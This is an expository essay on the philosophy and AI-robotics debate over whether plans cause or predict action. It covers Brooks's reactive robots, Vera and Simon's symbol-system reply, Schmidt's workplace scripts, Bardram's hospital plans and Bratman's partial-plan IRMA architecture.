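Shakey's troubles with the boxes began because its world model was wrong about a box and a door. Brooks proposed doing without a world model because "the world is its own best model". He explains that the world is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know, so a robot needs to sense it in the right way and often enough.

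Herbert also used the world in this way to coordinate its own parts. The modules that found a can drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can, but they sent the arm no message. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would pull in its arm as if it had found the can itself. Herbert did not need to remember whether it was on its way out or back. It had two sets of rules for which way to turn at doorways, and the distance between its fingers, which depended on whether they were holding a can, determined which set applied.

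This works only if the sensors can detect what matters. Gat points out that sonar can bounce off a wall at an angle and never return, so the wall seems to vanish. The robot would do better to remember that a wall was there a moment ago. A small memory solves that problem, but a planner's world model also predicts the effects of actions the robot has not taken. The robot can observe those effects only by acting, and some actions cannot be undone. Researchers have since proved, under certain assumptions, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

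### Plans in the eye of the observer

In the 1987 paper, Brooks accepted that plans are a useful abstraction for a robot's designer or observer, but held that they "provide nothing to a robot operationally". The robot Herbert later illustrated this best. People who watched it thought it was planning paths and building maps, but it was doing neither. Brooks borrowed an example from Herbert Simon, who was later one of Suchman's critics. An ant's path along a beach is complicated mainly because the beach is, and someone who ignores the beach will look for the complexity inside the ant.

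Brooks thought that people could be equally wrong about themselves. Surgeons have treated some patients by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters give information to one half and ask the other about it, the patient tends to invent an explanation, apparently sincerely, instead of admitting that they don't know. If these patients can invent reasons through introspection, Brooks argued, introspection is poor evidence that the rest of us act on plans.

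Herbert, like Pengi, shows that organized behavior is not sufficient evidence of a plan. But Brooks could be certain that Herbert had no plan only because his laboratory had built it. Nobody has that kind of access to a person, so the argument leaves open whether people plan. Brooks mentions that even for a worm with 302 neurons, for which biologists have a complete wiring diagram, how the circuits control its behavior was not well understood.

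Herbert bears more clearly on the prediction claim. As with Pengi, an observer who credited Herbert with a plan would have predicted an ordinary run quite well. But the observer would probably have gone wrong if someone had put a stapler between Herbert's fingers, because the hand closed on anything that broke the beam, and Herbert would presumably have set off home with the stapler. An observer can predict a robot's behavior by reading a plan into it, as long as conditions stay close to those the designer tuned the robot for.

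### Kirsh's objection

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that a surprising amount of activity could work the way Herbert did, but doubted that most human activity could. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), Kirsh took Brooks to hold that about 97 percent of what people do requires no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to recognize a property in different things and consider what else might have it. Someone with the concept of red can understand that apples and paint can both be red, even when no apples or paint are present.

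Kirsh calls an action situation-determined if what the agent can perceive from where it stands is enough to settle what to do. Doing a jigsaw puzzle is a good example. A piece either fits or does not, one correct placement never spoils another, and there are no dead ends, so the player has no need to look ahead. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that are different:

- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict;
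- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers;
- using information that is not stated from one's own point of view, such as a recipe or advice;
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper it will take to wrap a package;
- creative activities, including much of our use of language.

When you make tea for guests, the immediate situation may determine how you pour and stir, but you first have to make sure there are enough cups, water and biscuits. To arrange the tray, you have to consider how many things still have to go on it and whether the pile will stay up on the way to the parlor. Memory matters too. If you hear that a friend has broken both legs in a car accident, you will expect to see them on crutches and can recognize them from a distance, even though nothing you have seen would suggest it.

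Kirsh allows that a creature may be "pre-tuned to the future", as presumably a squirrel is when it buries nuts. The argument therefore depends on how often people face needs that neither evolution nor a designer has anticipated. Kirsh thinks they do all the time, and gives the example of a household robot sent to fetch a midnight snack. If the robot took whatever best satisfied its strongest current want, it could not weigh taste against diet, or turn down breakfast for a five-course lunch. A designer could in principle wire in a response for every case, but would need concepts to work out the responses, and the wiring would only hide those concepts. This resembles the doubt about whether Pengi's designers had done its planning.

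Brooks had a general answer to critics who pointed out things his robots could not do. He said that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though it does not play chess. Both camps hoped to explain intelligence eventually, and he thought both should be allowed to get there gradually. He also complained of "puzzlitis", the habit of testing systems on obscure cases, which makes them more complicated and less robust. His request for time is reasonable, but his complaint about puzzlitis does not apply to tea for six, which is not an obscure case.

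A better answer came from Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić programmed. When Toto recognizes a new landmark, a small group of its modules allocates itself to that place and forms links with the groups for neighboring places. When a person presses a button to choose a destination, the group for that place starts a signal that spreads along the links, adding up distances. When the signal reaches the group for Toto's current location, it indicates the direction of the shortest route. The signal keeps spreading as Toto moves, so Toto gets a new direction at each landmark.

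Toto can therefore act on things far beyond its sensors, which was one of Kirsh's requirements. Brooks concluded that such systems can have goals, predict what will happen and make plans, although not plans of the traditional kind. Toto's map does the computing itself, and Brooks insisted that he had never rejected all representation, only central, symbolic representations that a separate program manipulates.

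This is a real difference in design, but it narrows the 1987 claim considerably. Toto's map is a world model, because Toto uses it to predict which landmark comes next, and the spreading signal searches that model for a route. The search produces a policy for reaching a chosen place rather than a list of steps. Brooks had hoped to remove planners at successively higher levels of the hierarchy, but his own laboratory had put one back, in distributed form, at the level of choosing a route. That planner still handled only places, and nothing in it suggests how a robot would take advice or count cups.

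Brooks did not accept that a robot would eventually need a conventional planner on top of its reactive system. Other researchers were already adding symbolic reasoning to reactive systems, but he thought they had only pushed the limitations of that reasoning "a bit further into the future". He expected his own approach to "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and called this an empirical question.

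### The proposed test

In the reply to McDermott, Brooks had proposed a way to settle the dispute over plan execution. He contrasted it with the dispute between a theist and an atheist, which can be resolved only if one of them dies, and even then at most one of them learns the truth. Plan execution could be tested at once. Brooks wanted researchers to build real robots for real environments, some with traditional planning and execution monitoring and some with reflexes or subsumption, and find out which "work better and appear more intelligent". He expected the results to prove one side wrong, writing, "One of us will have to eat our words!" He saw no need to wait for faster computers, because he believed the job took very little computing if it was organized properly.

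Brooks did not quite have a fair comparison, in which both kinds of robot would do the same job with similar sensors. He judged that Allen did better than the Cart, an earlier robot at Stanford, on comparable tasks and with much less computation, but the two had different sensors. He acknowledged that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's. Allen dodged people in a corridor, Shakey brought three boxes together on request, and neither could have done the other's task. It was also odd for Brooks to judge robots by which appeared more intelligent, given his later warning about what observers read into robots. Even a clear winner would have settled only the design claim, since the best way to build a robot may not be the way people work.

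In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks conceded that nothing built so far came close to what many people dreamed of. The test as he stated it also left out robots that combine the two approaches. By 1998, Gat was describing as the de facto standard a design with a planner, a reactive controller below it, and a third layer connecting them.

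## Replies that plans do control action

Brooks proposed to settle the dispute by building robots with and without planners and comparing them. In a 1993 article in *Cognitive Science*, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that the robots without planners already supported the claim that plans control action, because those robots worked by manipulating symbols. Their defense widens what counts as a plan. The journal published answers from several of the critics with the article. Researchers who studied factories, offices and hospitals defended a more modest version of the claim, for plans on paper, after finding that workers followed written procedures.

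### What Vera and Simon mean by a symbol

For Vera and Simon, a symbol is a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns, behaving differently depending on whether they match. The pattern must also denote something, meaning that the system can use it to access an object or an action. A symbol may consist of magnetism in a computer or an arrangement of neurons in a brain. When someone sees a cat, perception creates a symbol in memory that denotes the cat. Another symbol may denote petting it, and motor processes turn that symbol into hand movements.

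A system can use symbols without planning. Vera and Simon describe the simplest link between a situation and a response as a production, a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". The rule is short because complicated processes outside it turn the light on the driver's retina into the symbol for a curve, and the symbol for turning into muscle tension. An experienced driver is unaware of nearly all of this, but Vera and Simon hold that a process can be symbolic whether or not the person is aware of it.

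In their account, plans project possible actions into the future, and people use them in two ways. A chess master looks many moves ahead to choose one, but isn't committed to the later moves and analyzes the position again after the opponent replies. A plan can also set subgoals on the way to a distant goal, with feedback determining what happens between them. They think most human plans are strategies, in which each action depends on current information. Their canoeist avoids the nearest rock first and then returns to the planned line, which was chosen partly to make such emergencies rare.

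The chess example fits the causal claim well, since the master moves the knight because of the analysis. But an observer who had read the analysis could safely predict only that one move.

### Pengi and Brooks's robots as symbol systems

Vera and Simon trace a sonar reading through a robot like Allen, from the map of obstacles to the commands that stop or turn the robot. The messages along the way are mostly numbers, but a number that stands for the distance to a wall is a symbol under their definition. They therefore call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

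Agre and Chapman stressed that Pengi does not attach a name to each bee. Vera and Simon reply that a symbol need not denote one fixed object. "The bee that is chasing me" denotes whichever bee is doing so, much as "she" denotes different people in different conversations and is still a symbol. They also argue that Pengi's markers must belong to its internal representation of the game, since they are not physically on the bees.

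Vera and Simon seem to be right that Pengi's markers are symbols, and Chapman had insisted that Pengi keeps state. But a marker on the bee chasing the penguin represents the present, and nothing in Pengi represents the move after next. Showing that Pengi uses symbols therefore does not show that it has a plan. Vera and Simon need their broader notion of a strategy to show that it has one.

They also doubted that such designs would work for harder tasks. A Pengo player controls a single penguin and can see the whole board, so the game requires little coordination and no knowledge of anything out of sight. Chuck Thorpe's group at Carnegie Mellon had built indoor robots that worked much like Brooks's, but these failed badly outdoors, and the group had to rethink the whole task for Navlab, its driverless vehicle. This is only weak evidence for the design claim, because a robot can fail outdoors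 for many reasons besides lacking a planner.

### The critics' answers

The longest answer, William Clancey's *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation* (1993), objected that Vera and Simon use "symbol" for two different things. A written sentence is a symbol for the person who reads it, who can rearrange it or decide that it means something else. Clancey calls this a first-person representation. A biologist can also treat a stretch of DNA as a code for some trait of an organism, but the organism never reads or interprets its DNA. The code is a symbol only in the third-person sense, for the scientist. Clancey explains that when the critics denied that there were symbols in the head, they meant symbols in the first-person sense.

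Clancey also complained that Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol system puts vending machines, cats and people in the same class. If all of them are symbol systems, the term does little to help someone design a robot or study a brain.

Agre (1993) and Suchman (1993) replied separately, in *The Symbolic Worldview* and *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Agre had earlier complained that one can view anything people do as planning, and the same complaint applies to symbols, at least when they are defined this broadly. In another reply, James Greeno and Joyce Moore preferred to reserve "symbol" for structures that someone interprets as representing something, which is close to Clancey's first-person sense.

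Greeno had earlier cited a well-known case in which someone needs three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. The person measures out half a cup, spreads it into a circle and cuts away a quarter, without multiplying the fractions. Greeno took such cases to show that the symbols people learn at school do not translate well into practical skills. Vera and Simon answered that this is the familiar problem of transferring learning to a new setting, and that the knowledge of how to divide the cheese may also be symbolic.

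Vera and Simon had a similar answer to Clancey's distinction, since their definition of a symbol, which covers DNA, doesn't require a conscious reader. So far, the two sides disagree mainly about what the word "symbol" means. LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations* quotes Donald Norman's remark from the same year that scientists defending an established method tend to discount the novelty of a new one, while supporters of the new method dwell on the old one's flaws. Vera and Simon did conclude that situated action was not a new approach to cognition.

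There is also a factual disagreement about whether the brain stores anything like the rules in a symbolic program. Vera and Simon point to thirty-five years of programs that successfully simulate human thinking. Clancey accepts that such programs describe patterns in behavior and are useful for teaching, but denies that they reproduce the mechanism that produces it. Drawing on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, Clancey proposes that the brain forms new combinations of neurons each time it coordinates perception with movement, and retrieves no stored instructions. Clancey presents this as a highly simplified set of hypotheses, and it is far from established. But the objection to arguing from simulations is sound without it, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

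Clancey concedes more about plans than Suchman's book did. People read, revise and follow plans, and doing so is itself an activity that requires interpretation. But when people tell themselves what they are going to do next, saying it changes how they then see and act, without a separate mental process having to look the sentence up later and translate it into movements. Clancey therefore rejects the plan-as-program view but still counts a plan as one of the causes of what a person does.

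### Four senses of "plan"

"Plan" by now had at least four meanings, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that Vera and Simon analyze, helps to separate them. A stack of disks of different sizes stands on peg A, and the player has to move it to peg C, using peg B as well, by moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the shortest solution has seven moves: 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C, 1 to C.

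A fixed sequence is that list and nothing else. A conditional plan adds branches for foreseen trouble, for instance "if disk 1 is not on B before the fourth move, put it there first". Vera and Simon describe a policy that needs no list:

1. Find the largest disk that is not yet on C, and aim to move it there.
2. If the move is legal, make it and go back to step 1.
3. If not, find the largest disk in the way, and aim to move that one to the remaining peg, the one that is neither where the first disk is nor where it should go. Then return to step 2.

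At the start, this rule selects disk 3. Disk 2 is in the way of disk 3, and disk 1 is in the way of disk 2, so the first move is disk 1 to C. If undisturbed, the rule produces the same seven moves as the list. Finally, a player may describe the solution afterward: "I moved the small ones aside, moved the big one and put the others back on top."

Suppose that a bystander moves disk 1 from B to C after the third move.

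| Sense of "plan" | What happens next | What someone who knows the plan can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | The fourth move would put disk 3 on disk 1, which is illegal, so the player is stuck | Every move until something interferes |
| Conditional plan | The player puts disk 1 back on B and continues | Also the moves after any interference for which there is a branch |
| Policy | Disk 1 is in the way of disk 3, so the player moves it to B | The next move, after a look at the pegs, and probably the finished tower |
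| Description made afterwards | It is still true, and leaves out the bystander | Nothing, because the game is over |

The conditional plan and the policy lead to the same move here. They differ if the bystander instead moves disk 2 from C to B after the sixth move, a case the conditional plan does not cover. The plan's next step is to move disk 1 to C. That move is legal, so the player makes it and finishes with disk 2 on the wrong peg. A player following the policy moves disk 2 back to C and then puts disk 1 on top of it.

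Vera and Simon also describe a program that solves the puzzle without looking at the pegs. To move a stack, it sets goals of moving everything above the bottom disk out of the way, moving the bottom disk, and moving the rest back on top. It breaks down the goals for the smaller stacks in the same way and stores the ones it has not yet achieved. These goals are a plan in quite a strong sense, because they represent actions that the program has not taken yet. Vera and Simon say that any interference leaves the program in "deep and incurable trouble".

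People use all of these methods. Vera and Simon report that newcomers often look for the largest disk and whatever blocks it, and that with practice they tend to plan the movement of whole stacks. Suchman's canoeist relies on skill once the action starts, but these players seem to have planned more as they became more skilled. The puzzle favors planning because the disks stay where the player puts them. Many people instead learn a rhythm in which disk 1 moves on every other turn, disk 2 on half of the remaining turns, and so on. As with Pengi, an observer cannot tell from an undisturbed game which of these methods produced the moves.

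Clancey rejects Vera and Simon's description of the change as a shift from situated action to planning. For Clancey, "situated" describes how a brain always works, even during dreams, so someone reciting a memorized rule is also acting situatedly. On this definition, how people solve the puzzle cannot be evidence against the critics' view that action is situated, but it cannot be evidence for that view either, because no way of solving the puzzle could count as unsituated.

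### If every policy is a plan

Vera and Simon's broad notion of a plan runs into the same kind of difficulty. In symbols, a strategy π gives the action at time *t* as

a(t) = π(o(1), o(2), …, o(t)),

where *o*(1) to *o*(*t*) are the agent's observations so far. But any system that reacts to its surroundings in a regular way has some such rule. If that is enough for having a plan, the causal claim is true of Suchman's Trukese navigator as well as of Pengi and thermostats. It then tells us only that what a system does depends on how it is built and what happens to it, which neither Suchman nor Brooks ever denied.

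Vera and Simon could reply that they mean strategies an agent stores as symbols, and they do say that people store strategies this way. But they define symbols so broadly that this excludes little. They allow that a rule may be wired into the nervous system, and even then they see every reason to regard the nerve signals as symbols.

A narrower definition of a plan gives the causal claim some content again. One could require that a plan represent actions the agent has not yet taken, and that changing this representation would change what the agent later does. The program that remembers its goals passes this test, because deleting a goal from its memory would alter the rest of the game. The chess master passes for the next move, but passes for later moves only if the master still uses some of the analysis after the opponent replies. Pengi and the player who looks for the largest misplaced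 disk each time both fail. On this definition, whether people act on plans is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by task and by person.

The broad notion also gives little support to the prediction claim, because an observer who knows the strategy still has to predict what will happen in the world, as with the canoeist's strokes. Three disks have only 27 arrangements, and the policy gives a move for each except the finished tower. An observer who knows the policy can always predict the next move by looking at the pegs, but can predict the one after that only if the bystander keeps away. The outcome is easier to predict, as it was with Shakey, because the policy's moves lead towards the finished tower from every arrangement.

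### Maps and scripts

By the 1990s, many researchers who designed computer systems for groups at work shared Suchman's view that plans work like a traveler's map. Kjeld Schmidt worked in this field at the Technical University of Denmark and acknowledged a large debt to Suchman, but in *Of maps and scripts* (1999) he argued that the evidence for her view was weaker than these researchers thought.

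Some of that evidence came from Suchman's earlier study, published in 1983, of an office that paid a company's suppliers. Normally, its clerks matched a purchase order with the receiving record and the supplier's invoice, and then paid. In the episode she analyzed, a supplier wanted payment for an overdue invoice for two items, and the purchase order was missing. The receiving record showed that eight items had arrived, but the file seemed to show payment for only two. Two clerks worked out step by step that the first page of another invoice was missing and that the company had already paid for four more items listed on it, which accounted for all eight. They could then pay the overdue invoice and fill in the missing records as though everything had happened in the proper order.

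Suchman concluded that the clerks' work produced the orderly procedure visible in the files, rather than being guided by it. Schmidt agrees that this describes the episode well. But the clerks were recovering from a breakdown, so the study does not show how anyone uses a procedure on an ordinary day, when all the papers are there. The clerks also relied heavily on the procedure, using their knowledge of it to work out which papers must have existed.

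Schmidt's main counterexample, which draws on a colleague's field study, is a factory that made cabinets for a company he calls Repro Equipment. The factory coordinated production with kanban, a Japanese system of cards. An operator who makes a batch of parts attaches a card to the container, and the card travels with it to the workstation that needs the parts. When the operator there has used them up, the card goes back to the first operator as an order for another batch of the same size. Nobody may make a part without a card, each container has one card, and every container is a standard type that holds a set quantity.

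Operators who received a card normally made the batch without looking for reasons not to. Schmidt therefore calls the system a script, meaning that at critical points it tells people what they may or must do next, whereas a map only helps them find their way. The cards gave no overview of the factory. Someone had worked out in advance how its tasks depended on one another and built the result into the number of cards and the size of the batches, so the operators did not have to work it out again.

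The system worked badly when demand changed suddenly. If the last parts for a rare model had just been used, a card would trigger an order for more, even though nobody might need any for months. A forklift driver who had heard of an urgent order would put that card in a back pocket for a while. Other operators ordered a new batch before the old container was empty. Both practices broke the written rules, but the managers were delighted when they found out, and the chief executive said the company would otherwise have gone bust long ago. Schmidt stresses that the operators changed the system only temporarily and never switched it off. It worked as before once the card was back in circulation.

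Schmidt concludes that scripts are norms and not causes, because workers can depart from them for good reasons. This argument uses too strong a sense of "cause". In the ordinary sense, the card was a cause of what the operator did, because the operator would have made different parts if a different card had arrived. The study therefore supports the moderate causal claim that a plan makes a difference to action without fixing every detail. It also gives limited support to the prediction claim. Someone who saw the cards could usually have predicted what each operator would make next, but would have been wrong about the card in the driver's pocket. Schmidt does not report how often such exceptions occurred.

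### A software project

The scripts at Repro Equipment were in place before the researchers arrived, but Schmidt also reports a case in which people invented a script because they could not manage without one. Foss Electric, a Danish manufacturer, was building an instrument to test raw milk. Its programmers had previously worked alone or in pairs, but this project had eleven programmers and produced about 200,000 lines of code. Sharing offices and holding the usual meetings no longer kept them informed of the state of the project, and at the worst point they almost gave up their goals for the software.

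They then introduced a paper form for reporting bugs. Whoever found a bug filled in a description and a first diagnosis. Three designers decided which part of the program was probably responsible, how serious the bug was and when it had to be fixed. They then passed the form to the programmer in charge of that part, who corrected the bug and reported back to the person who put the parts together. Copies of all the forms went into a binder that anyone could consult. According to Schmidt, the form eased the crisis, and about twenty testers and designers could not have handled the bugs without something like it.

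The form was a script for coordination that determined who had to act next and by what date, but it left the programmer to work out how to fix the bug. There was no comparable project without a form, so the evidence that it made the difference is mainly the participants' experience before and after. Rönkkö, Dittrich and Randall (2005), in *When Plans do not Work Out*, point out that studies of software development seldom look at replanning, and they use material from another project to show how coordination problems arise and how people can deal with them.

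### Planning on a hospital ward

Hospitals are a harder test because patients vary more than cabinet parts do. *Plans as Situated Action* (Bardram, 1997) reports on a study of a hospital in Aarhus, Denmark, with 370 beds and 1,700 employees. The study centered on a 24-bed ward whose typical patients had diabetes or were elderly people with osteoarthritis. Jakob Bardram and a colleague wanted to design a program for scheduling examinations, so they interviewed staff, held workshops, took part in daily work as observers, and examined the ward's documents.

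They found several kinds of plan in daily use. Treatment protocols set out the standard treatment for a standard disease, often starting with a list of diagnostic tests. Every afternoon the nurses also wrote a care plan for each patient for the next 24 hours, divided among the three shifts, and marked each task when it was done. A protocol that required a patient's temperature to be taken twice a day did not have to specify who should take it, because everyone knew this was the job of the nurse in charge of that patient.

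Bardram distinguishes a plan from its instantiation, the version that staff carry out for a particular patient. The standard list of tests for osteoarthritis might include a hip X-ray. If a patient, Mr. Jones, has no hip trouble, the staff leave out the X-ray, and they may add a blood test that is not on the list. A separate card shows which tests they have ordered and done for him. An observer using only the standard list would predict most of his tests but wrongly include the hip X-ray, and having the card would make the prediction more accurate.

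Some staff recorded only departures from the standard protocol. Such records are useful only if readers can safely assume that everything else followed the protocol, so the practice suggests that the protocols correctly described much of the treatment. Bardram gives no figures for how often staff followed them. He also had some reason to notice planning because he designed a planning tool, although the tool let users skip or change any appointment that a plan generated.

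### What makes a procedure bind

A pilot is much less free to ignore a takeoff checklist than a traveler is to ignore a map. The checklist leaves out almost everything about how to fly, but it requires the pilot to do certain things once each, in a given order. Schmidt describes it as a way to deliberately reduce the user's discretion where mistakes are dangerous.

A procedure can have this much force only if somebody has made the situations it covers sufficiently alike. Every flight has a takeoff, and every kanban container holds the set quantity, so the procedure's writers can work out beforehand what must happen. Schmidt thinks this similarity largely determines whether a procedure serves as a script or only as a map. The same procedure can also switch from one role to the other, as the accounting office's did when its papers went missing.

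Training supplies much of what a written plan leaves out. A pilot understands a checklist entry that would mean little to a passenger. Vera and Simon note that pilots practice more kinds of situations in simulators than they would meet while learning on real aircraft, so they have less to work out in the air.

Physical objects help keep people to a procedure. Some checklists have boxes to tick or a window that slides down to the next item, so the pilot does not have to remember how far the crew has got. At Foss Electric, a form arriving on a programmer's desk showed whose turn it was. At Repro Equipment, an operator without a card had no authority to make anything, and hiding a card could stop an order because the order existed only on the card.

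Workers also know that they may have to answer for what they do. Schmidt repeatedly calls this social accountability, but he describes no case in which anyone was punished, and the only reaction from management he reports is praise for people who broke the rules sensibly. This makes it hard to say what counts as following a procedure. If everyone at the factory understood the rules to include "unless you have a good reason", the driver with the card in his pocket was obeying them. Schmidt adopts the sociologist Egon Bittner's advice that researchers should find out what a rule means to the people who live with it before deciding that they have broken it. An outsider who wants to predict behavior from a written procedure also needs to know these unwritten exceptions.

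### How Suchman's side responds

At a conference in Boston in 1996, Suchman said that people typically misread her book as claiming that plans do not exist. Bardram, who reports the remark, adds that she still denied that plans generate action. The factory and hospital cases are consistent with the view that a procedure needs people who can apply it. Schmidt agrees that no procedure can describe an action completely, and he found that the operators used judgment whenever the orders on the cards were bad.

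In a 1994 article quoted by Bardram, Suchman offered another explanation of why organizations care so much about procedures. She described some computer systems as "technologies of accountability", meant to record actions for which people have to answer, as a bookkeeper's ledger does. Bardram cites studies of a print shop and of British medical practices in which such systems served the people who wanted the records and disadvantaged those doing the work. This is a reason to be cautious about treating records as evidence that workers followed a plan. The file that the clerks in the accounting office left behind, for example, was in perfect order but was not an accurate history of what they had done.

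The explanation works less well for the kanban cards. An operator made a batch because the card had arrived, before there was anything to record, and different cards would have produced different cabinets. Suchman can say that the operator's skill was also necessary, but the card could still have been one of the causes. The evidence favors Schmidt for routine work that someone has standardized in advance, but much less strongly for work like that of the accounting clerks, who knew what the finished file should look like and had to work out for themselves how to produce it.

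## Partial plans carried out by reactive systems

The cards at Repro Equipment and the protocols in the Aarhus hospital influenced what people did but left most of the details to them. Such partial plans settle some matters and leave the agent to decide the rest while acting. In 1987, the year Suchman's book came out, the philosopher Michael Bratman published *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, a theory of human action built around partial plans. If Bratman is right, plans can control action without being programs, and many of the critics' arguments apply only to plans used as programs.

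### Intentions as parts of plans

Decision theory describes an agent that compares the available actions and picks the best one given its beliefs and desires. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, object that real agents take time to do this, and that the world may change while they think. To solve this, Bratman treats intentions as a separate kind of attitude, alongside beliefs and desires. An intention is a commitment to act, usually as part of a larger plan.

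Someone who has decided to attend a meeting no longer has to weigh everything they might do with the afternoon. They have a definite problem to solve, which is how to get there on time. They can ignore invitations that would make them miss the meeting, and they can make other arrangements assuming they will be there. Their colleagues can assume this too, so plans also help people coordinate.

This works only if an agent's plans are consistent with each other and with what the agent believes. They also have to be fairly stable, since a plan that the agent keeps reconsidering saves no thinking. The agent has to work out the means in time to act, but often not much sooner, because planning the distant future in detail tends to waste effort. Someone may decide to buy a book and leave open which route to take and how to pay. Leaving things open also avoids conflicts. A plan to spend all one's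 cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves the payment method open, because a credit card will do. Bratman and colleagues want the agent to act on partial plans, whereas earlier planning programs produced them only as stages on the way to complete ones.

Some philosophers object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an agent, since intentions would still have a distinct function. The objection seems to matter just as little to the causal claim, since an intention made up of beliefs and desires can still be part of why someone set off for the meeting.

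*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, criticizes Bratman using reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes choices and learns from any mismatch between the outcomes and what it expected. The abstract disputes the view that an agent forms an intention before planning, and that this ends deliberation and shifts the agent's thinking from ends to means. People do discover, while working out the means, that a goal isn't worth the trouble. Bratman's theory allows for this but treats it as an exception, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how often it happens.

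### The filter and its override

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a specification for an artificial agent, which later writers call IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. The agent has beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for action, and the plans it has adopted. A means-end reasoner proposes ways of filling in the adopted plans, and an opportunity analyzer proposes options when the surroundings change.

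Each option goes to a compatibility filter, which checks it against the existing plans. If the option passes, a deliberation process weighs it against any competitors and produces a new intention. The agent normally ignores options that fail. But a second mechanism, the filter override, examines the same options for signs that one may be worth considering anyway. If it finds such an option, the agent reconsiders whichever intention conflicts with it.

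Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The first of its several jobs is to fix a terminal with a faulty display.

1. The means-end reasoner proposes replacing the picture tube, because tubes burn out regularly. Rosie adopts this intention and brings a new tube.
2. At the terminal, Rosie finds that the contrast is turned off. The opportunity analyzer proposes turning it up.
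3. This option fails the compatibility filter, because Rosie intends to fix the display by replacing the tube.
4. The option triggers the override anyway. A designer might have set the override to respond to any alternative that saves an expensive tube.
5. Rosie deliberates, drops the intention to replace the tube, and turns up the contrast. The intention to fix the display remains in place throughout.

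Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it does not. In this case caution paid off, but they describe five other cases with mixed results:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better than replacement | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because the thinking cost more than the improvement was worth |
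| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, because the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Uses the tube it brought | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Uses the tube it brought | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would hold up important work | Uses the tube it brought | Yes |

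No setting of the override gets every case right. If the designer makes it less sensitive, Rosie wastes less time reconsidering but misses more improvements. Cariani points out that an override that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. The override also has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything.

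The 1988 article does not specify what should trigger the override. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to check. A rule about price would make the agent consider the contrast control, but it could lead the agent to overlook an option whose advantages take some thought to see.

Cariani also quotes Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who tested the architecture in a simulated grid world, as saying that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple. The case for commitment therefore depends on how much work deliberation takes, as did the case against having Shakey replan after every step.

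### Which objections remain

Partial plans avoid the objection that plans need too much detail, since the agent can fill in the details as it acts. They also help the agent deal with unpredictability. Agre and Chapman had objected that a planner changes course only after its plan breaks down. But an opportunity analyzer could propose taking the pen on the desk even though nothing has gone wrong with the plan to fetch one from the kitchen.

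Filtering options only partly answers the objection about computation. Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that checks whether an option overlaps in time and space with actions the agent already intends, which a program can do quickly in many cases. They also suggest rougher filters that sometimes let through a bad option or block a good one. Filters reduce the number of options to weigh, but the means-end reasoner still has to find the means, and the complexity theorems apply to that problem.

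The problem of relating a plan to the situation remains almost entirely unaddressed. A filter that compared only times and places might not detect a conflict between turning up the contrast and replacing the tube, because Rosie could do one straight after the other. They conflict because they are two ways of doing the same job, and recognizing this requires some knowledge of displays. Rosie also has to notice that the contrast is relevant. Bratman and colleagues say that procedures for proposing new options and for monitoring plans as beliefs change still have to be designed. Agre and Chapman could fairly say that these procedures would need the same judgment they had found missing from executives.

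The theory does offer a defensible version of the causal claim. If Rosie had intended to do a different job first, it would have brought different equipment and considered different options. But someone who knew the plan would have predicted that the display would get a new picture tube and end up working, and only the second prediction would have been right.

### Preston's objection

The philosopher Beth Preston argues in *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2012), a book about how people make and use artifacts, that even partial plans play too large a part in theories of action. Allen, in a review with the same title, identifies Preston's target as "Centralized Control", the idea that a plan in someone's mind directs what they do. If every action requires an intention, and every intention a plan, then nobody can truly improvise. Theorists then have to explain obvious cases of improvisation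 by supposing that people make new plans as fast as they can think.

Preston holds that all skilled action is improvised at some level, and that much of it goes well without planning. Even the planned parts usually mix acts specified in advance with stretches of improvisation. A person who did everything according to plan would often fail, because they could not deal with problems or use lucky chances as they came up. Preston adds that most use of artifacts is collaborative, with no master intention behind it.

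Defenders of partial plans can accept much of this. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock describes a plan to walk to the kitchen door, go over to the espresso machine and make a cup of coffee. The plan does not specify where to put one's feet. It also leaves open whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first, which may depend on where one is standing or on whim. Pollock considers this good policy because a plan with few unnecessary commitments is less likely to interfere with later plans.

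The coffee example shows that people can improvise within a plan, but not that they always have one. Suppose two neighbors meet on the stairs and talk for twenty minutes. They take turns, return to earlier subjects and find a polite way to stop, so the conversation is well organized, but they may not have intended to have it.

One reply is that they were planning after all, a few words at a time. Cariani counts choosing and changing the topic of a conversation as clearly part of planning, and Hakli's *Improvisation as Online Planning* (2021) treats improvisation as planning done during the action. But this reply is close to the move Preston criticizes. It also leaves unclear what would count as acting without a plan, which was the problem with Vera and Simon's strategies.

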